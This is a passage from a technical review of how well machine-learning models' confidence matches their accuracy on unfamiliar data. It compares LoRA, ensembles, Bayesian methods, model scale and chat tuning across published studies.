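Other studies don't find that LoRA is always better calibrated, even on familiar data. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared it with full fine-tuning on a larger RoBERTa. LoRA had lower ECE on MNLI and a question-answering task, but higher ECE on film reviews and a small inference task. It was about as accurate as full fine-tuning, or more accurate, on all four.

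*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger difference against LoRA. In a single run on SNLI, RoBERTa had an ECE of 1.8 points with full fine-tuning and about 15 with LoRA. Mean confidence was 96% with full fine-tuning and 76% or 80% with LoRA, depending on its rank. The LoRA models were probably underconfident, since overconfidence of 15 points would put their accuracy near 60% or 65%, far below what RoBERTa usually achieves on this task. Yet LoRA's ECE on SNLI was only 1.28 in the earlier comparison, which used a learning rate chosen for accuracy. Knowing only that a model was fine-tuned with LoRA tells us little about its calibration, because the rank, learning rate and length of training also affect its confidence.

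For models with 7 billion parameters or more, the evidence doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning gives better calibration under shift. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) tested a training method with an added calibration term, which improved calibration under shift with LoRA on Mistral-7B and improved calibration with full fine-tuning on Llama 3-8B. But those experiments compare the added term with other training methods, not LoRA with full fine-tuning. Much of the other work at this size compares versions of LoRA with each other, including Bayesian ones such as *C-LoRA* (2025) and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026).

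These experiments do show that LoRA doesn't prevent large calibration errors under shift. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA on Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. ECE was 6.5 points on familiar questions and 5.6 and 7.1 on two similar sets. ECE rose to 26.5 on chemistry questions and 30.3 on physics questions, where accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%.

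## Do large pretrained models make ensembles and Bayesian methods unnecessary?

C-LoRA, which was badly calibrated on chemistry and physics questions, is a Bayesian method. An ordinary network has a single set of weights, though many other sets would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many such sets, giving more influence to those that explain the data better. Ensembles average the predictions of a few separately trained networks. The hope in both cases is that the predictions will differ on unfamiliar inputs, making the average less confident there.

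Ensembles did best overall in Ovadia and colleagues' tests of networks trained from scratch, but an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one. That computation could instead be used for a larger pretrained model, which might be well calibrated without averaging.

### How the methods work

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains several copies of a network on the whole training set. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order, so each one ends up making somewhat different mistakes. For a new input, every copy computes its own probabilities, and the ensemble's probability for a class is the average:

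ensemble probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) ÷ M

where M is the number of copies, or members. Training time, memory and prediction time all grow in proportion to M. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the researchers who introduced deep ensembles in 2017 found that five members were already much better than one and that going beyond ten added little.

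Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step, and engineers normally turn every unit back on afterward. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave the random switching on, pass the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, and average the 20 sets of probabilities. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction takes 20 passes.

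The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss rises when each weight moves away from its trained value.
3. Replace each weight with a bell curve centred on that value. The curve is narrow if the loss rises sharply, because the data pin the weight down, and wide if the loss hardly changes.
4. Draw several sets of weights from the curves and average their predictions.

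Engineers usually do this only for the last layer, so the rest of the network has to run only once per input.

For example, suppose a two-class model computes its score by multiplying a measurement by a single weight, which training has set to 1. A measurement of 2 gives 88% confidence and a measurement of 6 gives 99.8%. If the Laplace approximation gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over the curve lowers these confidences to about 84% and 96%. The predicted chance of error rises from 12% to 16% for the first measurement and from 0.25% to about 4% for the second. Uncertainty about the weight has more effect on extreme inputs because the measurement multiplies it.

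### Averaging can't raise confidence

Suppose three models classify the same photograph.

| | Dog | Cat | Fox | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Model C | 20% | 65% | 15% | 65% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The models' average confidence is 75%, but the ensemble's confidence is 60%. An ensemble's confidence can never be higher than its members' average confidence. Here, the ensemble's confidence is the average of the models' probabilities for its top class, "dog". Each of those probabilities is at most that model's own top probability, so their average is at most the average of the top probabilities. The same argument works for any number of models and classes.

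The ensemble's confidence equals its members' average confidence when they all choose the same class. If model C had given 65% to "dog", both would have been 75%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence below that average only on inputs where members choose different answers, not where they give the same answer different probabilities.

Averaging usually also raises accuracy, because the members' mistakes partly cancel. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both reduce the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy), which improves calibration for overconfident models and worsens it for underconfident ones, as in this hypothetical example.

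| | Members: confidence | Members: accuracy | Gap | Ensemble: confidence | Ensemble: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident members | 80% | 70% | +10 | 75% | 73% | +2 |
| Underconfident members | 70% | 75% | −5 | 65% | 78% | −13 |

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, fine-tuned networks on tasks from WILDS and found that ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single models, but became underconfident when the single models were already fairly well calibrated. On animal photographs from new camera locations, the Laplace approximation gave the best calibration of any method that used a single trained network. But an ensemble of Laplace models was the most underconfident of all the ensembles, with an ECE of 5.0 points, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

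The rule relates an average to the predictions that go into it. Dropout and Laplace average predictions from altered versions of the trained network, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the average will be less confident than the original network, though it usually is.

### One larger network instead of four smaller ones

The case that ensembles are unnecessary rests mainly on *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022). They trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then compared ensembles of these copies with more than 200 single networks from earlier studies. They tested on damaged images and on new test sets such as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

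In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two comparable ensembles. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks also performed about as well as the wider network, including on CINIC-10, a shifted test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10.

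Abe and colleagues then tested whether disagreement between members is a special warning of unfamiliar data. They measured a model's uncertainty about an input as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability. For an ensemble,

ensemble uncertainty = members' average uncertainty + disagreement

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. In the photograph example, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.540, made up of 0.387 from the members themselves and 0.153 from disagreement. Disagreement is also exactly how much lower the ensemble's Brier score is than the members' average, whichever class is right.

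Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images. But each member was also more uncertain about those images, so Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same. Disagreement was then nearly identical, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond what the members' own uncertainty provided.

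An ensemble was also no more accurate under shift than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data, and the same was true of the Brier score. Abe and colleagues measured calibration with a version of ECE based on squared gaps, because ordinary ECE on familiar data hardly predicted ordinary ECE on shifted data. By this measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single models with similar calibration on familiar data. The robustness results were the same for ensembles of mixed architectures and for Monte Carlo dropout.

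Abe and colleagues confirm that an ensemble is usually better than its own members, but they argue that a better single network can provide the same benefit. However, they matched the two options on performance, not on computation, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. The members of their ensembles also started from random weights, so the experiments are about model size and don't test whether pretraining makes ensembles redundant.

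### The same comparison with pretrained models

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles of pretrained models with single models that use a similar amount of computation. It tested vision transformers with about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters. Each step up in size takes about four times as much computation, the same increase as going from one model to an ensemble of four. The larger single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones, both in accuracy on ImageNet and on an overall reliability score.

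That score averages 139 measurements, including accuracy, calibration, learning from a few examples and the detection of unfamiliar categories, so a model can score higher without being better calibrated. The models that had learned their pretraining data best did better on most kinds of measurement, but calibration error was one of the few exceptions. The comparison is good evidence for using computation to make models larger if the aim is general performance, but weaker evidence if the aim is calibration.

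Tran and colleagues also kept a form of averaging. Their Plex models combine large pretrained models with BatchEnsemble, a substitute for a deep ensemble that needs far fewer weights. The members share one weight matrix in each layer, and each member rescales that matrix's rows and columns with its own two short lists of numbers. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each member adds only 1,536 numbers, fewer than a rank-8 LoRA update. To save time, Tran and colleagues used BatchEnsemble in only some of the later layers. They also replaced the last layer with one designed to express more uncertainty, such as a Gaussian process.

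The combined changes roughly halved ECE on familiar images, where it was already below 2.5 points, and lowered it by about 3 points on average across six other image sets. Two of those six contain ordinary test images with records of how people disagreed about the labels, so the average doesn't show how much the changes helped on the four shifted sets.

The same changes lowered the ECE of T5 language models by about 3 points on both familiar and shifted text. The shifted sets included HANS, on which T5 had been badly overconfident in Chen and colleagues' experiments. With these changes, which add little computation, a T5 with about 250 million parameters was better calibrated on average than an unmodified T5 with about 880 million. But Tran and colleagues evaluated the models without temperature scaling, which might have given the unmodified model some of the same benefit.

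### Ensembles of fine-tuned image models

The strongest evidence that ensembles still help pretrained models comes from Roschewitz and colleagues. For each of their eight image tasks, they drew random sets of three from the models they had already trained and averaged each set's predictions. Some sets contained models trained from scratch, and others contained fine-tuned pretrained models.

Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members with every recalibration method tested. Ensembles of fine-tuned models were much better calibrated than ensembles of models trained from scratch, so pretraining and averaging both helped. The best option overall was to fine-tune several pretrained models, apply temperature scaling to each, and then average their predictions.

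Roschewitz and colleagues compared each ensemble with the average performance of its three members, but an engineer could have kept the best member instead. They also didn't compare the ensemble with one pretrained model that needed three times as much computation, the alternative that Abe and colleagues recommend considering.

Seligmann and colleagues also found that ensembling made fine-tuned convolutional image models much more accurate and much better calibrated under shift, even though the members all started from the same pretrained weights and differed at first only in their last layers. The three tasks used wildlife camera photos of animals, satellite images of buildings and land use, and microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,139 genetic treatments. Combining an ensemble with another Bayesian method improved results only slightly more.

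The Bayesian methods that need less compute were less reliable. The Laplace approximation did well on the wildlife photographs, but it was much less accurate than the other methods on the satellite and cell images and tended to be overconfident there. Drawing more sets of weights hardly helped.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested whether to apply temperature scaling before or after averaging the ensemble members' predictions. Scaling after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data for most tasks, but scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data for every task.

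The signed gap may explain why. Suppose temperature scaling brings every member's gap to zero on familiar data. Averaging the members then lowers confidence and raises accuracy, which might leave the ensemble with a gap of −4 points. If a shift adds 9 points, the gap becomes +5. Scaling the ensemble after averaging would instead start its gap at zero, and the same shift would raise it to +9. Scaling first leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, which helps under shift, as it did for the image models that Hekler and colleagues tested.

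This explanation also fits the results with texture photographs, which lower a model's confidence. The photographs had helped single models under shift, but they often made ensembles' calibration worse on both familiar and shifted data, as expected if the ensembles were already underconfident.

If the explanation is right, part of an ensemble's benefit under shift comes from a general reduction in confidence, which an engineer could get from a single model by raising its temperature slightly, without the extra computation. But averaging also lowers confidence most where the members choose different answers. To measure how much this adds, researchers could adjust a single model and an ensemble to have the same signed gap on familiar data and then compare them under shift.

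### Combining two different kinds of model

Recalibrating an ensemble's members before averaging them can also improve accuracy. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022, *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*) combined a standard model, which is more accurate on familiar data, with a robust one, which is more accurate under shift. On four datasets, for example, the standard model was fully fine-tuned, while only the last layer of the robust model was trained. They scaled each model's confidence using familiar data, then averaged the two models' predictions. The table shows average accuracy.

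| | Familiar data | Eleven natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of the two after scaling | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Without the scaling step, an overconfident model can outweigh a better one in the average. If the standard model gives "cat" 99% and the robust model gives "dog" 80%, the average favours "cat" by 59.5% to 40.5%. If scaling lowers the standard model's confidence to 70%, "dog" wins by 55% to 45%. Across the 14 datasets tested, scaling before averaging raised the ensemble's accuracy under shift from 73.1% to 74.7%.

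Three of the 14 datasets contained an artificial, misleading pattern. In one, the training pictures mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land, but the test pictures reverse this. On these three datasets, averaging the standard and robust models produced an ensemble whose accuracy was between theirs.

The two models were not well calibrated under shift even after scaling. The standard model's ECE rose from 1.6 points on familiar data to 11.3 on shifted data, and the robust model's rose from 2.3 to 6.8. The ensemble seems to have been less overconfident, though. If the ECE figures cover the same eleven shifts as the accuracies, mean confidence was at most 76.5% for the standard model and 79.1% for the robust model, so the ensemble's was at most the average of these, 77.8%. With an accuracy of 74.5%, the ensemble was overconfident by at most about 3.3 points on average.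 Its ECE could be higher, because overconfidence on some datasets can cancel underconfidence on others in this average.

Averaging the weights of two models, as in the earlier fine-tuning experiments with CLIP, has a similar purpose and needs only one model at prediction time. But both models must have the same architecture, while an ensemble can average the predictions of any two models.

### Fine-tuned language models

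Ensembles helped much less when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, for two tasks, recognising toxic comments and predicting star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers. The ordinary model was overconfident by 31.6 points on toxic comments about the demographic group it handled worst. Averaging several models barely changed accuracy or calibration on either task, with one exception on the reviews.

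Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights end up too similar. But their image ensembles also shared pretrained weights and worked well, so this can't be the whole explanation. The failure on text may also be specific to DistilBERT, the only text model they tested. Tran and colleagues found that a deep ensemble of T5 models did well on MNLI and on a task of identifying what a chatbot user wants. BatchEnsemble with a Gaussian process last layer did better still.

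Other Bayesian methods had mixed effects on DistilBERT. Variational inference in the last layer gave the highest accuracy but didn't improve calibration, and on the reviews it made the model more overconfident. SWAG gave the best calibration. It collects the network's weights at several points late in training, fits a bell curve to them and samples from it. SWAG still left the model underconfident on the reviews, with an ECE of 4.1 points.

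For larger language models, LoRA lets ensemble members share the pretrained weights, so each extra member adds only a small update to store. Each member still needs its own pass through the network, because changes in the early layers alter everything that follows. LoRA members also have even more in common than the DistilBERT models did, so they may disagree too rarely to lower confidence. C-LoRA's large errors on chemistry and physics questions suggest that a Bayesian treatment of the adapters doesn't by itself keep a large language model calibrated when its accuracy falls.

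### What the extra computation buys

The table compares the computing resources each method needs with those needed for one fine-tuned model. Seligmann and colleagues measured the training figures for the Bayesian methods on their fine-tuning tasks.

| Method | Training time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | About 1× | 1× |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | About 1× | Slightly more than 1× |
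| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | About 1× | 20× |
| SWAG, 20 sets of weights | 1× to 1.5× | 20× |
| Variational inference, last layer | 1.6× to 3.7× | Slightly more than 1× |
| Ensemble of three | 3× | 3× |
| Ensemble of five | 5× | 5× |

Temperature scaling is the obvious first step because it takes very little computation, so an ensemble should be compared with a single pretrained model that has already been temperature-scaled. On Roschewitz and colleagues' image tasks, an ensemble of three models was still better calibrated under shift than its recalibrated members, but it took three times the computation. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so it is hard to say by how many points the ensemble lowered ECE.

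An engineer with three or four times the computation available could also move to a larger pretrained model instead of building an ensemble. The results for Plex support this for overall performance, but none of these studies compares the two options on ECE under shift after recalibrating both. The larger model is probably the better choice when one exists, because it also tends to be more accurate. An ensemble makes more sense when the engineer already uses the largest suitable model or has already fine-tuned several different ones. The choice also depends on the use, since a clinic may be able to run three models on each scan, while a battery-powered wildlife camera may have trouble running one.

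Large pretrained models therefore weaken the case for ensembles but don't eliminate it. The case for Bayesian methods that need less compute is weaker still, because their effect on calibration varied by task, and an engineer who doesn't know what shift to expect can't tell in advance whether they will help.

Distillation might reduce the computation needed for prediction. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single model to reproduce their ensemble's predictions, and Galil and colleagues found that distillation often improved calibration on ordinary ImageNet images. A distilled model would take more computation to train than other models of its size, but no more to run. It would be useful only if it learned to be less confident on inputs where the ensemble's members disagree, including kinds of input missing from its training data.

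## Do larger language models stay better calibrated on unfamiliar material?

A larger model is a good substitute for an ensemble only if it also stays well calibrated when the data change. Dan and Roth (2021) tested this for text classifiers in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*. They fine-tuned five versions of BERT with the same design and pretraining data, ranging from Tiny, with 4 million parameters, to BERT-Base, with 110 million. They also included ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT-Base but only 12 million parameters because every layer uses the same weights.

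On familiar data, size made no consistent difference. BERT-Base had the highest ECE of the six models on film reviews (8.07 points, against 4.49 for BERT-Tiny), but a lower ECE than BERT-Tiny on Quora question pairs (1.54 against 3.06). After temperature scaling, all six had an ECE between 0.80 and 1.41 on SNLI, about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.

Dan and Roth then took the models fine-tuned on SNLI and tested them on MNLI. The table shows accuracy and ECE in points, averaged over five runs.

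| Model | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MNLI (shifted) | ECE, MNLI | ECE, MNLI, temperature scaling | ECE, MNLI, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1% | 47.7% | 19.64 | 18.34 | 3.65 |
| Mini | 86.7% | 56.6% | 15.61 | 12.92 | 6.17 |
| Small | 87.2% | 57.6% | 14.55 | 11.16 | 6.82 |
| Medium | 88.7% | 63.1% | 15.43 | 9.38 | 6.91 |
| ALBERT | 89.1% | 67.1% | 8.36 | 8.13 | 4.18 |
| BERT-Base | 89.3% | 69.9% | 7.25 | 4.06 | 4.98 |

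The larger models were generally better calibrated on MNLI, and temperature scaling made the trend clearer, as it did for image models on corrupted images. ALBERT has about a ninth of BERT-Base's parameters, but its ECE was close to BERT-Base's and it was nearly as accurate, which suggests that accuracy matters more here than the number of parameters.

If nearly all of the calibration error on MNLI was overconfidence, mean confidence fell between the two datasets by 12 to 17 points for Tiny and by 9 to 15 points for BERT-Base. Tiny's confidence therefore fell about as much as BERT-Base's, and possibly more, but its accuracy fell by 34 points while BERT-Base's fell by only 19.

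On tweets, model size made little difference. Every model was 86% or 87% accurate, and after temperature scaling the six ECEs were all between 7.1 and 8.1.

Label smoothing removed the advantage of size. Tiny, the most overconfident model, improved the most and ended with the lowest ECE on both shifted datasets. Part of its improvement on MNLI came from a 9-point rise in accuracy, compared with 1.5 points for BERT-Base. The benefit of size under shift therefore depends on the training method, even within one model family.

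Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with base versions (109 to 140 million parameters) and large versions (335 to 350 million) of the five pretrained models in their study. The large versions usually had a slightly higher ECE on familiar data and a lower one on shifted data. On commonsense reasoning, however, the large versions were better calibrated on familiar data too. Models with lower ECE under shift also tended to make fewer mistakes there, so this study doesn't separate calibration from accuracy either.

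Newer classifiers have the same problem. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option, using HANS, the set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on superficial shortcuts. A 27-billion-parameter model was 94.0% accurate with an ECE of 3.2 points, and a 4-billion-parameter model did about as well (93.3% and 3.0). Two 9-billion-parameter models from different families had ECEs of 7.5 and 8.7. With only 300 test pairs, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 3 points, but calibration clearly doesn't follow model size here.

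### What is unfamiliar to a model pretrained on the web?

In these experiments, the fine-tuning data determine what counts as familiar. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, has no fine-tuning data. Users give it a prompt, which is text for it to continue. Its pretraining data may include film reviews, tweets and image captions, so moving from one to another isn't clearly a shift. A test is unfamiliar only if the pretraining data contain little that resembles it, and outsiders can rarely check this because most developers don't publish those data. Researchers therefore use proxies for unfamiliarity, each of which can be misleading.

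**Events after the training cutoff.** A model can't have learned about an event from text written before it happened. Language also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models generalise worse as the gap in years between their training text and the test text grows, especially when the test text is the more recent. The cutoff must be right, though. *FOReCAst* (2025), a set of questions about future events, warns that models trained after an event was settled may have seen information about its outcome. A recent date also doesn't make a subject new, since next year's football results look much like last year's. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that when models forecast numerical series, familiarity with a type of series still affected their scores on data from after their training, enough to change which model ranked first.

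**Rare facts.** Each PopQA question comes with the monthly Wikipedia page views for the thing it asks about. *I-CALM* (2026) used these to separate common facts from rare ones and found that two chat models were better calibrated on the common ones. Page views don't measure how often a fact appears in training data, though, since hundreds of websites may copy an article that few people read.

**Low-resource languages** have little text online. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) asks the same questions in each language so that they are equally difficult. Its literature review reports that accuracy falls most sharply in low-resource languages and that calibration is worse there. The model's training data may still include the English originals and their answers, which could make the questions easier. Clumsy translation can make them harder for reasons unrelated to the language.

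Even tasks much harder than most training material may be familiar to a model. Solutions to competition problems often appear online, so a model may reproduce an answer that it couldn't work out. The way researchers choose hard questions can also affect measured calibration. SimpleQA, for example, contains short factual questions chosen because they were hard for two OpenAI models. Choosing questions that a model gets wrong lowers its accuracy without necessarily lowering its confidence, so that model and similar ones may look more overconfident than they would on other difficult questions.

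Test answers that leak into the training data could also distort comparisons between larger and smaller models. If larger models memorise more of that data, leaks will raise their accuracy most and make them seem better at unfamiliar questions than they are.

### Reading confidence from answer letters

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured the calibration of four base models at Anthropic, an AI company. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They had the same architecture and the same 850 billion tokens of pretraining, so differences between them come from the number of parameters.

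They got confidence from multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. The prompt gives a question and its options, labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ends with "Answer:".
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the researchers look only at the letters.
3. The most probable letter is the model's answer, and its probability is the confidence.

Suppose the model gives 60% probability to B, 12% to A, 8% to C, and the other 20% to words that aren't among the options. A common practice is to divide each letter's probability by the letters' total of 80%, which raises the confidence in B to 75%.

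The letters matter because the same answer can be written in many ways. A model asked to name the first US president would divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, so the probability of any one version would understate its confidence. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter.

On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, ECE fell with model size in almost all cases, and it fell when the prompt included five solved examples instead of none. The largest models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of difficult logic questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

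Accuracy and ECE had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks. This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't explain the effect of size, because it compares tasks rather than models. Larger models were more accurate, and Kadavath and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes at equal accuracy. The solved examples came from the tests themselves, so they made the material more familiar as well as showing the format.

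A small change to the question format, replacing the last option with "none of the above", sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration much worse, even for the 52-billion-parameter model. The model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples didn't help. When asked instead whether a single proposed answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

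### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA and recorded the share that were correct. They then added a new output layer and fine-tuned the whole model to predict that share from the question alone. The estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, particularly for the larger models.

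To see whether this carried over, they tested the 52-billion version on arithmetic, passage completion (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and maths problems (GSM8K). The table compares training on trivia alone with training on everything except GSM8K. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a question it can answer than to one it can't, so guessing gives 0.5. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

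| Test | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks | Ranking, trivia only | Ranking, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.194 | 0.042 | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.431 | 0.108 | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability to rank questions transferred better than calibration did. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, yet its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have achieved. Most of the errors on new tasks were underconfidence, but on GSM8K, which was in neither training set, training on four tasks instead of one turned underconfidence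 into overconfidence.

Larger models ranked questions better on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Their calibration on new tasks generally improved as well, except on LAMBADA.

Some of this skill may be a sense of which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different data and compared their estimates on questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average estimate was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher for questions it could answer than for questions only the other could answer. The estimates did respond to new information, though. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the 52-billion-parameter model's estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

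### Does size help beyond accuracy?

Higher accuracy may explain the effect of size here too. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, while one that is right 20% of the time can be overconfident by up to 80.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found no calibration advantage for larger base models. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

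When base models answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy on any of the four datasets, and models with a billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated. SimpleQA is the most relevant dataset because its questions are so hard, and the small models had appropriately low confidence on it.

Their explanation is that pretraining removes easily corrected errors. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some type of question but right only 60% of the time. If all the other answers are treated as one, its average loss (negative log-likelihood) is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all such questions reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should make this correction if the model's internal state already reflects how likely each answer is before it starts writing. Language model developers also usually stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas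 developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. This reasoning applies equally to small and large models.

Only part of this argument has a formal proof, and the proof assumes that the test questions resemble a sizeable part of the pretraining data. It therefore gives no reason to expect good calibration on material unlike that data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception for this reason, although Kadavath and colleagues found large models well calibrated on it when the answer options were visible. Base models also became less well calibrated on maths when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and were usually underconfident.

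Both findings about size could be right. Answering with a letter requires a model to match each letter to its option, which small models may do badly, while sampling written answers doesn't test that skill. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the gains on BIG-Bench came partly from handling the format better and not only from judging uncertainty better.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a substitute for scale. Pythia models share published training data, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measured how much recalibration could reduce the next-token loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest reduction was 0.044%, for the biggest model. Recalibration reduced the loss by less than 0.01% for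 each of seven DataDecide models trained on the same web collection, with 7 million to 1.28 billion parameters. The correction from 70% to 60% confidence above, by comparison, cuts the loss by about 3%. A better correction might find more error, so these figures are lower bounds on the calibration error, but they show no improvement with size.

Longer text gives a less favourable picture. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how unpredictable a base model's own writing is, by its own probabilities, with how unpredictable it finds human writing. In a calibrated model the two are equal. They found that the models' writing was too unpredictable and became more so as it went on. For stories and Wikipedia passages, the error hardly changed with size in Pythia and Llama 2. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 it fell roughly as

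error ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.13

so a model 144 times larger would have about half the error. For computer code, the exponent in these newer families was about −0.35, which would cut the error by more than 80%.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare material causes the difference. In their simplified model, a word seen only once in training can derail the text if the model produces it. If the word of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a word scales as the amount of training data raised to the power 1/α − 1. Ordinary text has an α near 1, so the exponent is about zero and more data barely lowers the chance, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. Code has an α of about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33 and the chance falls as data increase. Three datasets are too few to establish this relationship, but it suggests why scale might not remove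 problems with rare facts.

Studies of factual questions have found that larger models are sometimes better calibrated. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested how well models judge their own answers about relations between things, and the largest models were the best calibrated. But the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only a mild improvement with size, which varied by model and by how confidence was measured. A low expected calibration error (ECE) also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes a method whose scores had a low ECE at every model size but sometimes barely separated true statements from false ones.

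When models state their confidence in words, the improvement in calibration with size seems to come entirely from higher accuracy. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that larger models had lower ECE and were right more often, while median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%.

None of these studies measures answer probabilities on clearly unfamiliar questions across a family of models trained on the same data. Pythia would suit such a test because researchers can search its training data for the questions and their answers. Reporting accuracy and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each model size would show whether a larger model's confidence falls further on questions it can't answer.

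## Are chat models worse calibrated than their base models on unfamiliar tasks?

Nakkiran and colleagues found that even small base models were fairly well calibrated when they answered questions directly, but few people use base models. Developers turn them into chat models with further training, usually in two stages.

- Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model learns from requests paired with written answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers.
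- Preference tuning. The model learns to give answers that people, or an automated judge, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's preferences and scores the chat model's answers during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no second model. It uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

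Researchers often cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the claim that chat tuning damages calibration. Later comparisons mostly support the claim, though the damage varies widely between models. They provide less evidence on whether the damage is greater on unfamiliar tasks, because few researchers also measure calibration on text like the tuning data.

### Why tuning might raise confidence

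Instruction data usually contain one answer to each request, even when many would do. If a request to name a fruit comes with the answer "apple", training pushes the probability of "apple" towards 100%. Pretraining also shows the model one continuation at a time, but it includes so many similar passages that the model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs. Tuning sets are far smaller, so a model can learn their particular answers and become overconfident, as Guo and colleagues saw in image networks that had fitted their training data. Tuning sets also cover a narrow range of subjects, and training on them does not correct the model's confidence on the subjects they leave out.

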